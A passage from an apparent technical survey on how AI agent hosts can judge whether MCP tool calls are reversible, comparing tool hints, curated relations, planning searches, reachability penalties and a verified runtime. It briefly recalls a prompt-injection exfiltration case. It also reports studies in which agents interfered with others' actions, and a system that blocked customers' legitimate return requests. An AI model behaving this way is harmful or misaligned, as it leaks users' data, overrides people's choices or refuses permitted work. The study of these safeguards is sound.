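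| Uncompensated residue | The agent abandons a trip but still owns a non-refundable flight | A provisional booking, or a cancellation that works | No |
| Premature effect | An offer letter goes out before approval, which a manager then denies | A preview, or a hold that expires | No |
| Contaminated speculation | Invitations name a room that another branch of the task has released | A record of which effects depend on which | No |
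| Conflicting effects | Two coding agents publish incompatible changes to the same file | Something that puts the changes in order | No |
| Phantom compensation | A supplier acts on an offer that the agent later withdraws | Control over who sees an effect, and when | No |

Even the idempotent hint, the one partial success, is of limited use for payments. It indicates that repeating a payment with the same arguments has no further effect, but a user may want two identical payments, such as for two tickets at the same price. The usual solution is an idempotency key, a unique code that the caller attaches to each intended payment so that the payment service can distinguish a retry from a second purchase. A tool can accept such a key as an argument, but no annotation declares it, so a host has to find it in each tool's schema.

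In the flight example, the two booking tools would probably have the same hints, because each adds a booking, deals with an outside company and isn't safe to repeat. The agent can't learn from those hints that the hotel is refundable and the flight isn't. Trofimov and Novikov suggest a read-only quote or a hold that reserves a seat for a limited time. A quote would have shown the agent, before it bought anything, that the total of €1,600 exceeded its €1,500 budget. A server can already offer a quote tool, but its author has no standard way to declare that the quote tool goes with the booking tool, so a host can't make the agent get a quote first.

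The table overstates the case against hints as a guide to undoing actions. Several of the anomalies concern repetition or ordering, and the maintainers promote hints mainly for deciding when to ask a user, which is much less demanding than coordinating transactions. The rows on residue, premature effects and phantom compensation matter most for reversibility, and hints help very little with those.

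Better declarations would not be enough on their own either. After the lost confirmation, the agent could pay again, carry on, request a refund or give up, but each option risks a different anomaly, and waiting only postpones the choice. The payment service has to either report what happened or recognise the retry. If it can do neither, an honest tool author can only declare that it can't. That declaration is still useful, because the host could ask the user before the first payment. Similarly, an agent can't complete two irreversible purchases from different companies as a single step, because it might crash between them. Both companies would have to support reserving first and confirming later. Trofimov and Novikov therefore call declarations a precondition for recovery procedures, not a replacement for them.

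Their best argument for putting these facts in a shared protocol is that it would reduce duplicated work. They compared six research systems that help agents avoid or repair such failures. None covers all eight anomalies, and each relies on notes that its own developers attach to tools for the ones it does cover. So two teams that connect agents to the same airline must each work out how its cancellations behave, although the author of the airline's server could write this down once for both.

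### Reversibility Classes

Waghmare and Sufi propose their Reversibility Classes, a five-level scale from R0 to R4, as a shared vocabulary for such declarations. The examples in the table come from the mail and file server and the travel bookings.

| Level | Criterion | Suggested policy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes no outside state | Run | search_mail |
| R1, restorable | The agent can fully restore the earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Run, then notify the user | create_draft, move_to_trash |
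| R2, compensable | A known further action makes up for the effect at a bounded cost | Ask, or draw on a pre-approved budget | A hotel booking with a cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes a person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | empty_trash, while the provider may still help |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or compensate for it | Never run unattended | send_mail |

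R1 combines all three requirements for full restoration. The scale separates the two trash tools, which the hints could not, and it has a level for bookings with a cancellation fee. A tool's record can also include an undo window, such as the 30 days that Google keeps a trashed file.

A record begins with a base level that covers the tool's broadest effect. An ordered list of rules can then change the level for particular arguments, and the first matching rule applies. For example, a delete_file tool with an argument called "permanent" would have a base level of R4, and a rule would lower this to R1 when "permanent" is explicitly false. If the agent leaves the argument out, the call stays at R4 unless another rule covers that case. A tool that the software doesn't recognise also gets R4, unless a trusted server has supplied hints.

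Waghmare and Sufi warn that a rule which lowers the level should describe a narrow, safe form of the call rather than just check that nothing looks dangerous. A database query that begins with SELECT, the command for reading, may still call a function that changes data. Good rules are therefore laborious to write for any tool that accepts free text or code.

A host can also make a call reversible by saving the earlier state first. For the tool that overwrites a document and keeps no previous version, the host's operator can declare what the host will save, how to restore it and how long the copy will be kept. The software can then treat the edit as R1, but only once it has confirmation that the copy exists. If saving fails, the edit keeps its original level. A saved copy can't lower the level of a disclosure, and it doesn't cover a payment or a change in access rights that the same call triggers.

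None of the four hints can describe this arrangement, because something the host did makes the call reversible. The operator still has to build the backup and make sure that restoring it won't erase anyone's later work, since Waghmare and Sufi's software checks only that the declaration is complete and that someone has confirmed the backup.

The software can also raise levels. Once an agent has read data in a session, a guard raises the level to R4 for any call that could send data out, unless the operator has approved every destination. In the earlier example of the stolen bank statement, this would have stopped the agent from fetching the attacker's page, even though the fetch tool was honestly marked read-only.

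A finer scale is useful only if people apply it consistently, and the evidence that they do is discouraging. Waghmare and Sufi built a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers with AI assistance, and still call every entry a draft. Sufi then rated 148 tools from a sample of 150, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. These ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were more severe for 67 and were milder for six.

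The registry's and the review's classifications differ most at R1, the level at which a host can avoid the most approval prompts. The registry placed 31 tools there. The review kept one at R1 and moved the other 30 to R2 or above, where the software requires approval by default. A host that followed the registry would therefore not have been told to pause for any of those 30 tools.

The reviewer was a co-author who had seen the AI's suggestions, so this was not an independent test. Some of those suggestions were also mistaken. Part of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might observe a change and who would have to reverse it. Anyone who fills in a "reversible" field will have to make assumptions about both, probably without writing them down.

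### How POLAR searches for a way back

*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) calls for a different kind of declaration, in which a person called the curator states how the tools in a domain relate to one another. Software then uses these relations to search for a sequence of calls that would undo a proposed action. It can use only relations that a person wrote by hand, or that an AI model drafted and the curator approved.

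There are five relations. Each of the first three has a weight w between 0 and 1 for the curator's confidence in it.

| Relation | Meaning | Score |
|---|---|---|
| inverse_of | Another tool exactly undoes this one | w |
| bounded_reversibility | The effect is reversible while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| compensates | Another tool makes up for the effect at some loss | w × (1 − loss) |
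| irreversibly_consumes | The tool uses up something that nobody can replace | 0 |
| external_side_effect | The tool sends something to an outside party | 0 |

When an agent proposes a call that would change something, POLAR does the following:

1. It rebuilds the current state from the database and the calls made so far.
2. It looks up the relations that could undo the proposed call or calls, starting with the last, and checks any conditions against the current state.
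3. It combines these into an inverse sequence, scores each step, and gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step.
4. It refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence, or if the score is below 0.80.

Written out, the score of a sequence π is

φ(π) = min φ(u), taken over the steps u in π

For instance, a step that depends on a condition might score 0.99, and one that compensates at a small loss might score 0.855 (a weight of 0.95 and a loss of 0.10 would give this score). A sequence of these two steps scores min(0.99, 0.855) = 0.855, so POLAR allows the action. If the sequence also includes emailing someone a certificate, which is an external side effect, the score becomes min(0.99, 0.855, 0) = 0, and POLAR refuses.

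Taking the minimum ensures that several easy steps can't outweigh an irreversible one, but it also ignores how small losses accumulate. Ten steps of 0.855 score the same as one, even though all ten would succeed only about 21% of the time if each figure were an independent chance of success. POLAR totals the losses, but uses the total only to choose between sequences that have already passed.

The score also combines two quantities that a host would want to keep separate. A score of 0.855 could mean that the curator is certain of an 85.5% refund or 85.5% confident of a full one. And because the score treats loss as a fraction, a 10% fee on a €30 booking counts the same as a 10% fee on a €30,000 one.

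Passing the check doesn't prove that the undo will work. The version Kang and colleagues tested checks conditions against the state before the call. It doesn't simulate the state after the call or try out the inverse sequence, which they describe as a hypothesis that people can inspect.

### POLAR's results

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle simulated customer-service requests for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. They used six models and attempted 150 runs for each combination of model and domain, with and without POLAR. The benchmark rewards each run for completing the task, and they compared the average rewards.

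| Domain | Models that improved, out of six | Change in average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 4 | −0.119 to +0.182 |
| Retail | 1 | −0.242 to +0.029 |
| Telecom | 3 | −0.060 to +0.053 |

Average reward rose in only eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, the four weaker models improved. The smallest Qwen model's reward rose from 0.351 to 0.462, and when Kang and colleagues matched runs of the same task, the 95% interval for the gain was 0.057 to 0.184. The two strongest models did worse with POLAR on airline tasks, and the reward for each fell by more than 0.2 on retail tasks. This pattern isn't encouraging for today's leading agents, which are far stronger than any of the six models tested, though six models are too few to establish a trend.

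The airline gains may not come from the search for an inverse. Kang and colleagues reran the airline tasks with parts of POLAR switched off, and one version kept only the inverse_of relation. The airline's tools have no exact inverses, because booking again after a cancellation creates a new reservation number, so this version could not undo anything and refused nearly every change. It gained 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. Each version had its own baseline and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the two results are effectively the same. A host could apparently have got the same benefit by blocking every write, which requires declaring only which tools are read-only. Presumably, blocking the weak agents' wrong changes raised their scores more than blocking their right changes lowered them.

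The share of decisions that pass also depends on the threshold. In a separate set of logged airline decisions where the search had found at least one candidate sequence, 36.6% had a sequence that scored 0.80 or more. Every decision would have passed at a threshold of 0.50, but only 17.6% would have passed at 0.85. These figures depend on the curator's weights, which nobody has compared with how often real reversals succeed.

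What POLAR blocked helps explain the retail losses. It most often refused the tools for returning and exchanging delivered goods, and for one model alone it blocked 150 attempts to return an order. A customer who asks to return a pair of shoes usually wants the return to happen, whether or not it can be reversed. In the earlier rule for when to ask, p × m × q × L > c, POLAR estimates something like p, the chance that the call is irreversible. It ignores m, the chance that the user doesn't want the call, which is small when the user has just requested it.

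Asking the user to confirm would suit these cases better than refusing, and POLAR has a mode that does this. Kang and colleagues withheld that mode's comparative results because their archived figures conflicted with the table they had submitted. Their evidence therefore counts against using reversibility to block calls, but doesn't show how well it would work for deciding when to ask. It also can't show how much harm POLAR prevented, because nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or harmless.

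### Proposals to extend MCP

MCP contributors have also asked for more annotations. Changes to the protocol go through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and in March 2026 the MCP project listed five open SEPs on annotations.

| SEP | Title | Status in March 2026 | On the list of active SEPs in April 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | Trust and Sensitivity Annotations | Draft | Yes |
| 1984 | Comprehensive Tool Annotations for Governance/UX | Draft | Yes |
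| 1561 | unsafeOutputHint | Proposal | No |
| 1560 | secretHint | Proposal | No |
| 1487 | trustedHint | Proposal | No |

The April list comes from Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter*, which set up a group to discuss such changes and still listed the first two as drafts. Model Context Protocol had adopted none of the five by late November 2026, when its index of accepted and final SEPs included no new annotations.

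The five proposals seem mostly concerned with data and trust. SEP-1913 would label the information passing through a tool, for example as private or as coming from a particular source. A software kit for trying it out, which kapil8811 submitted in *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, includes a field for "outcome severity". Severity is related to reversibility but doesn't determine it, since a severe outcome may be easy to undo and a trivial one impossible. SEP-1984 has the broadest title, and an early draft of it prompted Hefner's question about what a host would do differently.

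A hint about undoing has also come up outside the five SEPs. Dumbris describes a "reversibleHint" that would distinguish moving a file to the trash from deleting it permanently, and attributes it to a discussion thread on the protocol's repository. MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) mentions the same thread. But Dumbris promotes MCPProxy, so the two posts are weak evidence of wider support, and a discussion thread has no formal standing.

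The idea still deserves a proper proposal. It passes Hefner's test because a host could skip the prompt for move_to_trash and keep it for empty_trash, which the current hints can't support. It would also distinguish saving a draft from sending an email without relying on openWorldHint. However, a yes-or-no value can't express the 30-day limit or a cancellation fee, and a flight-booking tool would have to be marked irreversible because bookings at some fares can't be undone.

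*SEP-1862* (SamMorrowDrums, 2025) would help with fares. It proposes that a host could send a tool's name and intended arguments to the server before a call and get back hints for that particular call. It gained a sponsor and became a draft in February 2026, but it isn't in the November index either. On its own, it would refine only the existing hints. A delete_file tool would still count as destructive whether the agent asked to move a file to the trash or delete it permanently. A host would therefore need both SEP-1862 and a reversibility field.

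If cancelling costs €40 until Friday, a declaration has to include that fact for the host to have it before the call. The maintainers would probably call a reversibility field a contract and refer its proposer to the authorisation system, but that system can only permit or forbid a cancellation and has no field for the fee or the deadline.

The maintainers let tool authors start now by adding extra fields, under a private name, to a part of the tool's description called _meta. A company that runs both the host and the server could publish cancellation terms there and act on them. Other hosts would ignore the fields, but a record of actual use would make a better case for a new annotation than a design document would.

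### The objection that it is still a declaration

gyorgy argues that SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 would let honest servers express more without making dishonest ones any easier to detect. This applies equally to a reversibleHint, or to an R-level that a server's author supplies.

A detailed declaration helps catch honest mistakes, though, because other people can test it much more fully than a label such as "not destructive". If a record lists deleting the draft as the way to undo create_draft, a reviewer can create a draft in a test account, delete it and compare the mailbox before and after. Waghmare and Sufi want recovery declarations to be testable in this way, and their own tests found that a documented method of undoing a Git commit lost part of the earlier state when a merge was pending.

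Tests like these can't show who would have seen a change in real use, because a test account has no outside readers. They are also impractical for confirming that flights are non-refundable, since each test would lose the fare. Trofimov and Novikov recommend distinguishing properties that someone has established from those that are assumed or unknown. MCP's hints don't record which of these applies, only whether the author set a value or left it out.

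Another answer is to have someone other than the server's author write the declarations, as both POLAR and Reversibility Classes do. This removes the author's opportunity to lie, but someone else has to do the work. The registry covers only 536 tools, while Trofimov and Novikov counted 98,291 on public remote servers, and an entry can go out of date whenever a server changes.

Richer schemes also create new ways to be wrong. In MCP, a missing hint normally leads to an extra prompt. POLAR is just as cautious about a tool with no declared relations, but Kang and colleagues concede that it can wrongly approve a call if a curator has declared a way to undo it but left out an irreversible effect. For example, a curator might correctly record that cancelling compensates for a hotel booking, but forget that the booking tool also emails the itinerary to a client. The search would then find a cheap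 way to undo the booking and approve it, although nobody can recall the email.

A declared undo also commits a server to more than a hint does. If the server accurately sets readOnlyHint to true, the host needs nothing further from it. If the server declares that a later call will restore a file or refund a payment, it also has to carry out that call. The server may be offline by then, or its owner may have changed the terms. A host that skipped a prompt because of the declaration would find this out only when it tried to undo the action.

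## The case for computing reversibility instead of declaring it

Someone who knows the current state and what every available action does to it can work out whether a call is reversible by searching for actions that would undo it. For a deleted file, the search succeeds in one step if the file is in the trash and the service has a restore function, and fails if the file is permanently gone. Anyone who can run this search has little use for a hint, because the hint is only someone's guess at the result.

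### Searching for a way back

Automated planning is the branch of AI that looks for sequences of actions leading to a goal. In its classical form, a state is the set of facts that currently hold, such as "the report is in the Work folder". An action has preconditions, which must hold before anyone can take it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. Write a[s] for the state that results from taking action a in state s, and π for a sequence of further actions. Action a is reversible in s if some available π gives

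π[a[s]] = s

In *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning*, Morak, Chrpa and colleagues give the example of loading a package onto a truck. Unloading reverses this action for any package, truck or place. Reversal must restore the original state exactly, so compensating for an action's effects doesn't count.

A stricter property, universal uniform reversibility, requires the same reverse plan π to work from every state in which the action is possible. This can hold only if the action's preconditions determine the value of every fact that the action or π touches. Otherwise, two different states could lead to the same resulting state, and no single plan could return to both. A tool that moves files to the trash has this problem if it also accepts files that are already there.

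The search can take a lot of computation. In planning terms, a tool resembles an action schema, which has blanks for its arguments, and a call resembles a ground action, which has them filled in. Morak and colleagues prove that no program can always correctly tell whether a schema is reversible in every state that meets a given condition, if that condition can be any sentence of first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some"). With a fixed set of objects, a program can always answer, but the memory it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the problem's description. For ground actions, *On the Reversibility of Actions in Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2020) had already shown that checking for reverse plans of limited length is harder than ordinary planning with the same kind of limit. The paper also proposed faster algorithms that find reverse plans for only some states.

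These are worst cases, and a search over the few functions of a file service would probably end after a step or two. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Undo for Cloud Management via AI Planning*, applied the method to Amazon's cloud, for people who try something out and then want the original state back. Taking the obvious opposite action doesn't always work. For example, attaching a storage volume to a running machine is easy, but detaching it might cause trouble. Weber, Wada and colleagues (2013), in *Supporting Undoability in Systems Operations*, built a prototype that relies on an abstract model of what each operation does. Somebody has to write such a model and update it as the provider changes its service.

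An operation may also have more than one possible outcome. For such operations, Med, Chrpa and colleagues distinguish weak from strong reversibility in *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions*.

### Relative reachability

A search that returns only yes or no gives the same answer for one lost file as for a hundred. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) proposed a graded measure for reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. At each step the agent's reward falls by β × d, where d measures how many options it has closed off and β sets the weight of that penalty. The agent will still break eggs to make an omelette, because the reward is large, but it will walk around a vase when crossing a room, because the detour reduces its reward only slightly.

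The measure starts from the reachability of one state from another:

R(x; y) = γ^N

Here N is the number of steps on the quickest route from x to y, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1. If there is no route, R is 0. (Where outcomes are uncertain, R is the expected value under the best strategy.) The penalty compares the current state with a baseline, such as the state before the agent acted:

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

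The sum runs over every state s in the set S, so d is the average loss of reachability. States that have become easier to reach count as zero, so they can't offset the losses.

In a simple example, a single file can be present, in the trash or gone. Trashing it, restoring it and emptying the trash each take one step, and γ is 0.9.

| State to reach | From "present" | From "in the trash" | From "gone" |
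|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| In the trash | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Gone | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

With "present" as the baseline, moving the file to the trash makes one state slightly harder to reach, so the penalty is (0.1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 0.033. Emptying the trash then makes two states unreachable, and the penalty rises to (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 = 0.633. The second penalty is 19 times the first, but an honest author may set destructiveHint to true for both tools. If γ is 1, delay is ignored and the penalties are 0 and 0.667, so only the irreversible step is penalized.

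The result depends on whose actions the calculation includes. The mail and file server described earlier has no restore tool, but a file's owner can restore it from the trash through Google Drive. If the calculation includes only the agent's own tools, the file can't be restored, and the penalty for trashing it is 0.333. That penalty would be right for an agent working overnight with nobody to help it, but too high for one whose user is watching.

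Relative reachability is also less sensitive to scale than it first appears. Suppose there are many such files, all present at the start, and γ is 1. Permanently deleting one gives a penalty of 0.667, two gives 0.889 and three gives 0.963. By the tenth file, the penalty is so close to 1 that further deletions barely increase it. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to states that people value, which could help, but someone would have to choose the weights.

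*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) generalised the idea as attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for raising or lowering its ability to pursue a set of other goals, compared with doing nothing. In the paper's small simulated worlds, as few as five randomly generated goals were enough to discourage side effects. The method needs the best achievable value for each goal, which is hard to calculate outside such worlds. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) therefore replaces these values with scores from other models or simple checks when applying the method to language-model agents.

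### What would have happened anyway

The choice of baseline matters as much as the formula. If the baseline is the starting state, an agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing anything. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a simulated restaurant where a dish of sushi moves along a belt towards a hungry customer. An agent penalised for lost reachability took the sushi off the belt to stop the customer from eating it, which would be irreversible. An office agent with the same baseline might try to stop a colleague from deleting her own old files.

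Comparing the current state with a world in which the agent never acted removes that incentive but gives the agent a reason to undo its own work. When the task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had never acted. The baseline that worked best in tests was the state that would have resulted if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The software then has to simulate what happens next both with and without that action, because an action's harm may come later.

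The trash, with its 30-day limit, is an example of delayed harm. Suppose each step lasts a day and the model represents the trash as a single state. With a discount of 0.9, running the two versions forward raises the penalty for trashing only from 0.033 to 0.046, because the loss is 30 steps away. With a discount of 0.99, the penalty is 0.49. The designer's choice of discount decides whether moving a file to the trash looks almost harmless or nearly as bad as destroying it.

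With that baseline, relative reachability avoided the unwanted behaviour in all three main test worlds. But for each world, Krakovna and colleagues picked the β that gave the best results on a score the agent couldn't see. That score already took safety into account, and nobody has one like it for a live mailbox.

### What real software doesn't supply

Computing reversibility requires a transition model, which specifies the state that follows each action. A tool's schema lists its arguments and describes the tool in ordinary language, but it doesn't give the tool's effects in a form that a planner can search. An incomplete model can be worse than none. If the model of a mailbox records only which messages it contains, an agent can send an email, delete the stored copy and appear to have returned to the starting state, even though someone has read the message.

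Computing reversibility also requires a manageable number of states. A folder of 100 files, each present, trashed or gone, has 3^100 states, or about 5 × 10^47. Krakovna and colleagues calculated reachability between every pair of states, and they concede that this exact measure isn't tractable beyond simple grid worlds. They suggest using a set of representative states instead, but choosing that set means deciding in advance which losses matter, much as whoever writes a hint does.

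Finally, the calculation needs a forecast of what others will do. Whether an agent can withdraw an offer depends on how soon the supplier acts on it. Doing nothing can also be hard to define as a baseline. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash, so spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty by comparison.

A declared hint requires none of this. A developer who knows that a tool deletes things can set one value in a few seconds, and any host can read it. It's easy to see why people accept a declaration in place of a computation, or combine the two, as in the inverse search of Kang and colleagues, which computes a way to undo an action from relations that a curator has declared.

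### Declarations that a compiler checks

Programming-language researchers faced a similar problem in the 1980s. A compiler can run two parts of a program at the same time if neither changes data that the other uses, but it has to know their side effects first. To find those, it must trace which procedures call which. When a program can pass procedures around like any other value, the compiler can only approximate the calls, and the approximation may be poor.

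In *Types and Effects*, an MIT thesis supervised by David Gifford, Lucassen (1987) proposed giving every expression an effect as well as a type. The type describes the value the expression may return, and the effect describes what it may do to the program's memory, which the language divides into regions. Programmers write some of these descriptions, and the compiler infers the rest and checks that they all agree with the code. The compiler can verify effects exactly, so they don't have to be estimated. Lucassen and Gifford (1988) presented the approach to other researchers in *Polymorphic Effect Systems*.

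An MCP hint describes a tool's effects without any check that the description is correct. In Lucassen's language, a program fails to compile if a procedure declared free of side effects writes to memory. If a developer makes the same mistake in an MCP hint, nothing catches it before the tool changes something.

*Polymorphic type region and effect inference* calls the need to specify types, regions and effects burdensome in real programs, and later researchers worked on inferring them. Effects identify what a piece of code may touch, which is its footprint, but an agent's host also needs to know whether anyone can restore it afterwards.

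### Undo levels in L3M

*L3M*, which a group at Amazon published in September 2026, adds the missing step. The group wrote its runtime in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. A tool in this runtime can reach the outside world only through effect classes, such as writing files or using the network, and its footprint is the list of classes it uses. The build rejects code that bypasses these classes.

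Each effect class has an undo ceiling, the most that anyone may assume about undoing its effects. The ceilings, from strongest to weakest, are read-only, reversible, agent-reversible and irreversible. From these the runtime computes a review tier for each tool:

1. It takes the weakest ceiling among the classes in the tool's footprint. A tool that edits a file and also runs a shell command counts as irreversible.
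2. It converts the ceiling into a tier. An irreversible tool is "wild", and a reversible one is "tame".
3. It checks for tokens, which are unforgeable permissions that limit a tool's reach to, say, certain folders or web hosts. If a token bounds every class in the footprint, a wild tool becomes tame.

By default, the runtime sends every call to a wild tool for review, while agents use tame tools without asking. A tool's author can declare its calls harder to undo than its footprint implies, but the runtime won't start if the author declares them easier to undo. Unlike with hints, the check on reassuring claims therefore doesn't depend on trusting the author.

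| What the tool does | Undo ceiling | Does a token limit its reach? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes files in the agent's own folders | Reversible | Yes | Tame |
| Commits code to the agent's own branches | Agent-reversible | Yes | Tame |
| Sends code to a named remote repository | Irreversible | Yes | Tame |
| Fetches pages from named hosts | Irreversible | Yes | Tame |
| Runs a shell command with no network | Irreversible | No | Wild |
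| Runs a database query on a remote cluster | Irreversible | No | Wild |

The third and fourth rows show that the tier doesn't measure reversibility. Nobody can take back code that others have already downloaded, but the tool counts as tame because a person approved the destination in advance. An email tool whose token allowed it to write only to ten listed colleagues would also count as tame, and an agent could send one of them the wrong salary figures without review. *L3M* concedes that limiting the destination does not make every disclosure to it acceptable. A host that wants to know whether a call can be undone should check the ceiling rather than the tier.

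Restricting an agent to tame tools lowers its success rate. The Amazon group ran 37 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, with three attempts at each. The agent's success rate was 41.7% with a shell and no review, and 27.0% with only tame tools. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reached 59.5% with every permission check off, though its shell could use the network and the Amazon runtime was untuned.

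Having a second AI model review shell calls, instead of removing the shell, left success about the same but required roughly 85% more model calls. Only 2.4% of reviewed calls ended in a disagreement for a person to settle. The two models eventually agreed that around 90% of shell calls were safe, so the tier was too severe for most of them. These tests measured completed work, not how much damage the restrictions would prevent.

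### The declarations that remain

A critic could reply that the runtime still depends on declarations, because it computes its tiers from undo ceilings that people at Amazon declared. If they had wrongly called a class reversible, every tool that used that class would inherit the mistake.

The critic is right, but there are now far fewer declarations, and different people write them. *L3M* lists about two dozen principal effect classes, few enough for a small group to examine closely, whereas the tools on public MCP servers come from many unrelated developers. A new tool needs no new declaration as long as it uses existing classes. The people who declare the ceilings also maintain the runtime, which its users have to trust anyway. A class with no entry counts as irreversible and unbounded, so a forgotten entry leads to extra review.

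The Amazon group's stronger reply is that a reassuring ceiling needs evidence. Anyone can declare a class irreversible without justification, since that is the weakest claim. To declare one reversible, a developer has to supply an undo operation and a proof that it works. For an operation o and a state s, the proof must establish that

apply(reverse(o), apply(o, s)) = s

whenever the first operation succeeds. Without the proof, the code doesn't build. An agent-reversible class needs the same proof, along with a statement of what others may already have seen.

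Before a tool writes to a file, for example, the runtime saves the old contents. The proof defines a write by the contents required beforehand and the contents it leaves, and undoing the write swaps the two. If someone else has changed the file in the meantime, its contents don't match what the undo requires, so the undo doesn't run. A plain restore from a saved copy lacks this check, so it erased a second writer's work in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

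However, the proof covers a model of the file store, so it holds for the real store only if that store behaves like the model. The Amazon group includes a named assumption that Git, the version-control system that holds the saved copies, returns the same bytes it was given. The copies also last only until Git clears out old data, so reversibility again has a time limit.

The evidence is weakest for read-only classes. A developer only has to name a check that the operations write nothing and an assumption that the underlying software changes nothing. *L3M* describes these as references, not proofs. Yet read-only is the most reassuring of the four ceilings, and a mistake here would be as hard to notice as a false readOnlyHint, although far fewer people could make this mistake.

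The approach also gives a reversible ceiling only to classes that concern files, builds and calculations the runtime controls. A tool that reaches Gmail or Google Drive would have to use the network, and the network class is irreversible. If the five mail and file tools all went through that class, search_mail and empty_trash would have the same ceiling, and a token for Google's servers would make both tame. For these tools, the computed ceiling contains less information than MCP's four hints.

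A developer could improve on this by writing separate effect classes for mail and files and declaring restoration from the trash as an undo. The proof would then need a named assumption that Google's restore function returns the file unchanged for up to 30 days. That assumption is still a declaration about someone else's software, but a tester with a spare account could check it, because the Amazon group's rules require each named assumption to list the observations that would prove it false.

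## How often the hints are present and correct

Ordinary MCP servers don't come with the kind of proofs the Amazon runtime requires. A host that connects to one usually has only the tool's name, its description and any hints the author supplied. Measuring how often authors supply hints is easy, because anyone can ask a public server for its tool list, but measuring how often the hints are right is harder because it requires working out what each tool really does.

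### The census of remote servers

Trofimov and Novikov took a snapshot of the official MCP registry, a public list of servers, on 27 July 2026. They left out about half of its 18,688 servers, which had no remote address, because testing them would have meant running unknown code. They requested a tool list from each of the other 9,234. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291 tools. They never called a tool, so their census covers what developers declare about their tools and can't show whether the declarations are true.

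At least one of the four hints was present on 74.0% of the tools, and all four on 61.7%. But a single publisher supplied 44,227 of the tools, or 45.0%, and set all four hints on every one. Without that publisher, the share with any hint falls to 52.8% and the share with all four to 30.3%. The most common combination (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) appears on 39.9% of all tools in the census but only 7.3% of those from other publishers.

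Trofimov and Novikov describe that combination as the publisher's template. A template may be accurate, for instance if thousands of tools all fetch public data, but it shouldn't count as thousands of separate judgements. Other publishers seem to distinguish between their tools. Among servers with several tools and at least one hint, 76.7% used more than one combination.

The figures for destructiveHint are less encouraging. It is present on 65.8% of tools, but most of those are also marked read-only, which makes the hint meaningless. Only 12.9% of tools have a destructiveHint that applies, and 3.1% declare that they may destroy something. Without the large publisher, these two figures are almost the same, at 11.7% and 3.2%.

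The census figures imply that a host following the protocol's cautious defaults would treat between 29% and 37% of the tools as possibly destructive, depending on how many read-only tools omit destructiveHint. Tool authors explicitly marked only 3.1% of tools this way, so about nine in ten of the tools the host treated as possibly destructive would get that label only because the hint was missing.

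### Why other counts are lower

For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) randomly drew 400 servers that people install on their own computers from npm, the main store of JavaScript packages, and tried once to start each. Only 195 ran, and 58.8% of their 2,766 tools had no hints. In an earlier set of reference and popular servers that he had chosen by hand, 41.5% of tools had none.

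In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) instead ranked GitHub projects by popularity (stars) and kept 100 servers after screening. Only 325 of the 1,856 tools on these servers had annotations.

| Source | Sample | Tools | Share with annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trofimov and Novikov | Reachable remote servers | 98,291 | 74.0% |
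| Trofimov and Novikov | The same, without the largest publisher | 54,064 | 52.8% |
| Afsar | Local servers chosen by hand | About 200 | 58.5% |
| Afsar | Local servers drawn at random | 2,766 | 41.2% |
| Shi, Fu and colleagues | Popular GitHub servers | 1,856 | 17.5% |

The results vary partly because server authors tend to annotate either all of a server's tools or none. In Afsar's random draw, 72 servers had hints on every tool and the other 122 had none. A sample of 1,856 tools from 100 servers therefore reflects closer to 100 decisions than 1,856, and a few large servers can change the result substantially.

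The way each study chose its servers also affects its results. Afsar attributes the better figure in his hand-picked set to its reference servers, which tend to have hints. Choosing servers by GitHub popularity may make hints look rarer, because projects with many stars are often older and some probably predate the hints. The interface published by Model Context Protocol allows an annotations field to contain just a display title, so some of the 325 tools may have no hints, and even the 17.5% may be slightly too high.

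Remote servers may also have more hints because their owners want the servers listed in a directory. Anthropic and OpenAI both require hints for listing, and Anthropic's *What is MCP?* gives missing annotations as the most common reason for rejection, accounting for 30% of cases. Developers who publish small packages for local use don't have to pass such a review.

Some suppliers generate hints in bulk. StackOne labels each action in its connector catalogue with an effect, such as "read", "write" or "delete", and computes the hints from that label. This fills gaps quickly and is probably more consistent than setting each hint by hand, but a mistake in the rule would affect every tool with that effect. Someone other than the server's author can also supply hints. IBM's *Tool Annotations* explains how the operator of its ContextForge gateway, which sits between hosts and servers, can add or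 change them. A host behind such a gateway may therefore receive hints for tools that the census counted as having none.

### Hints compared with draft labels

A host can detect a missing hint and apply the default, but it has no such protection against a wrong one. Waghmare and Sufi made the most detailed comparison of hints with what tools do. They checked the hints against the draft labels in their registry, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). They could do this for 481 of the 536 tools, from 14 servers.

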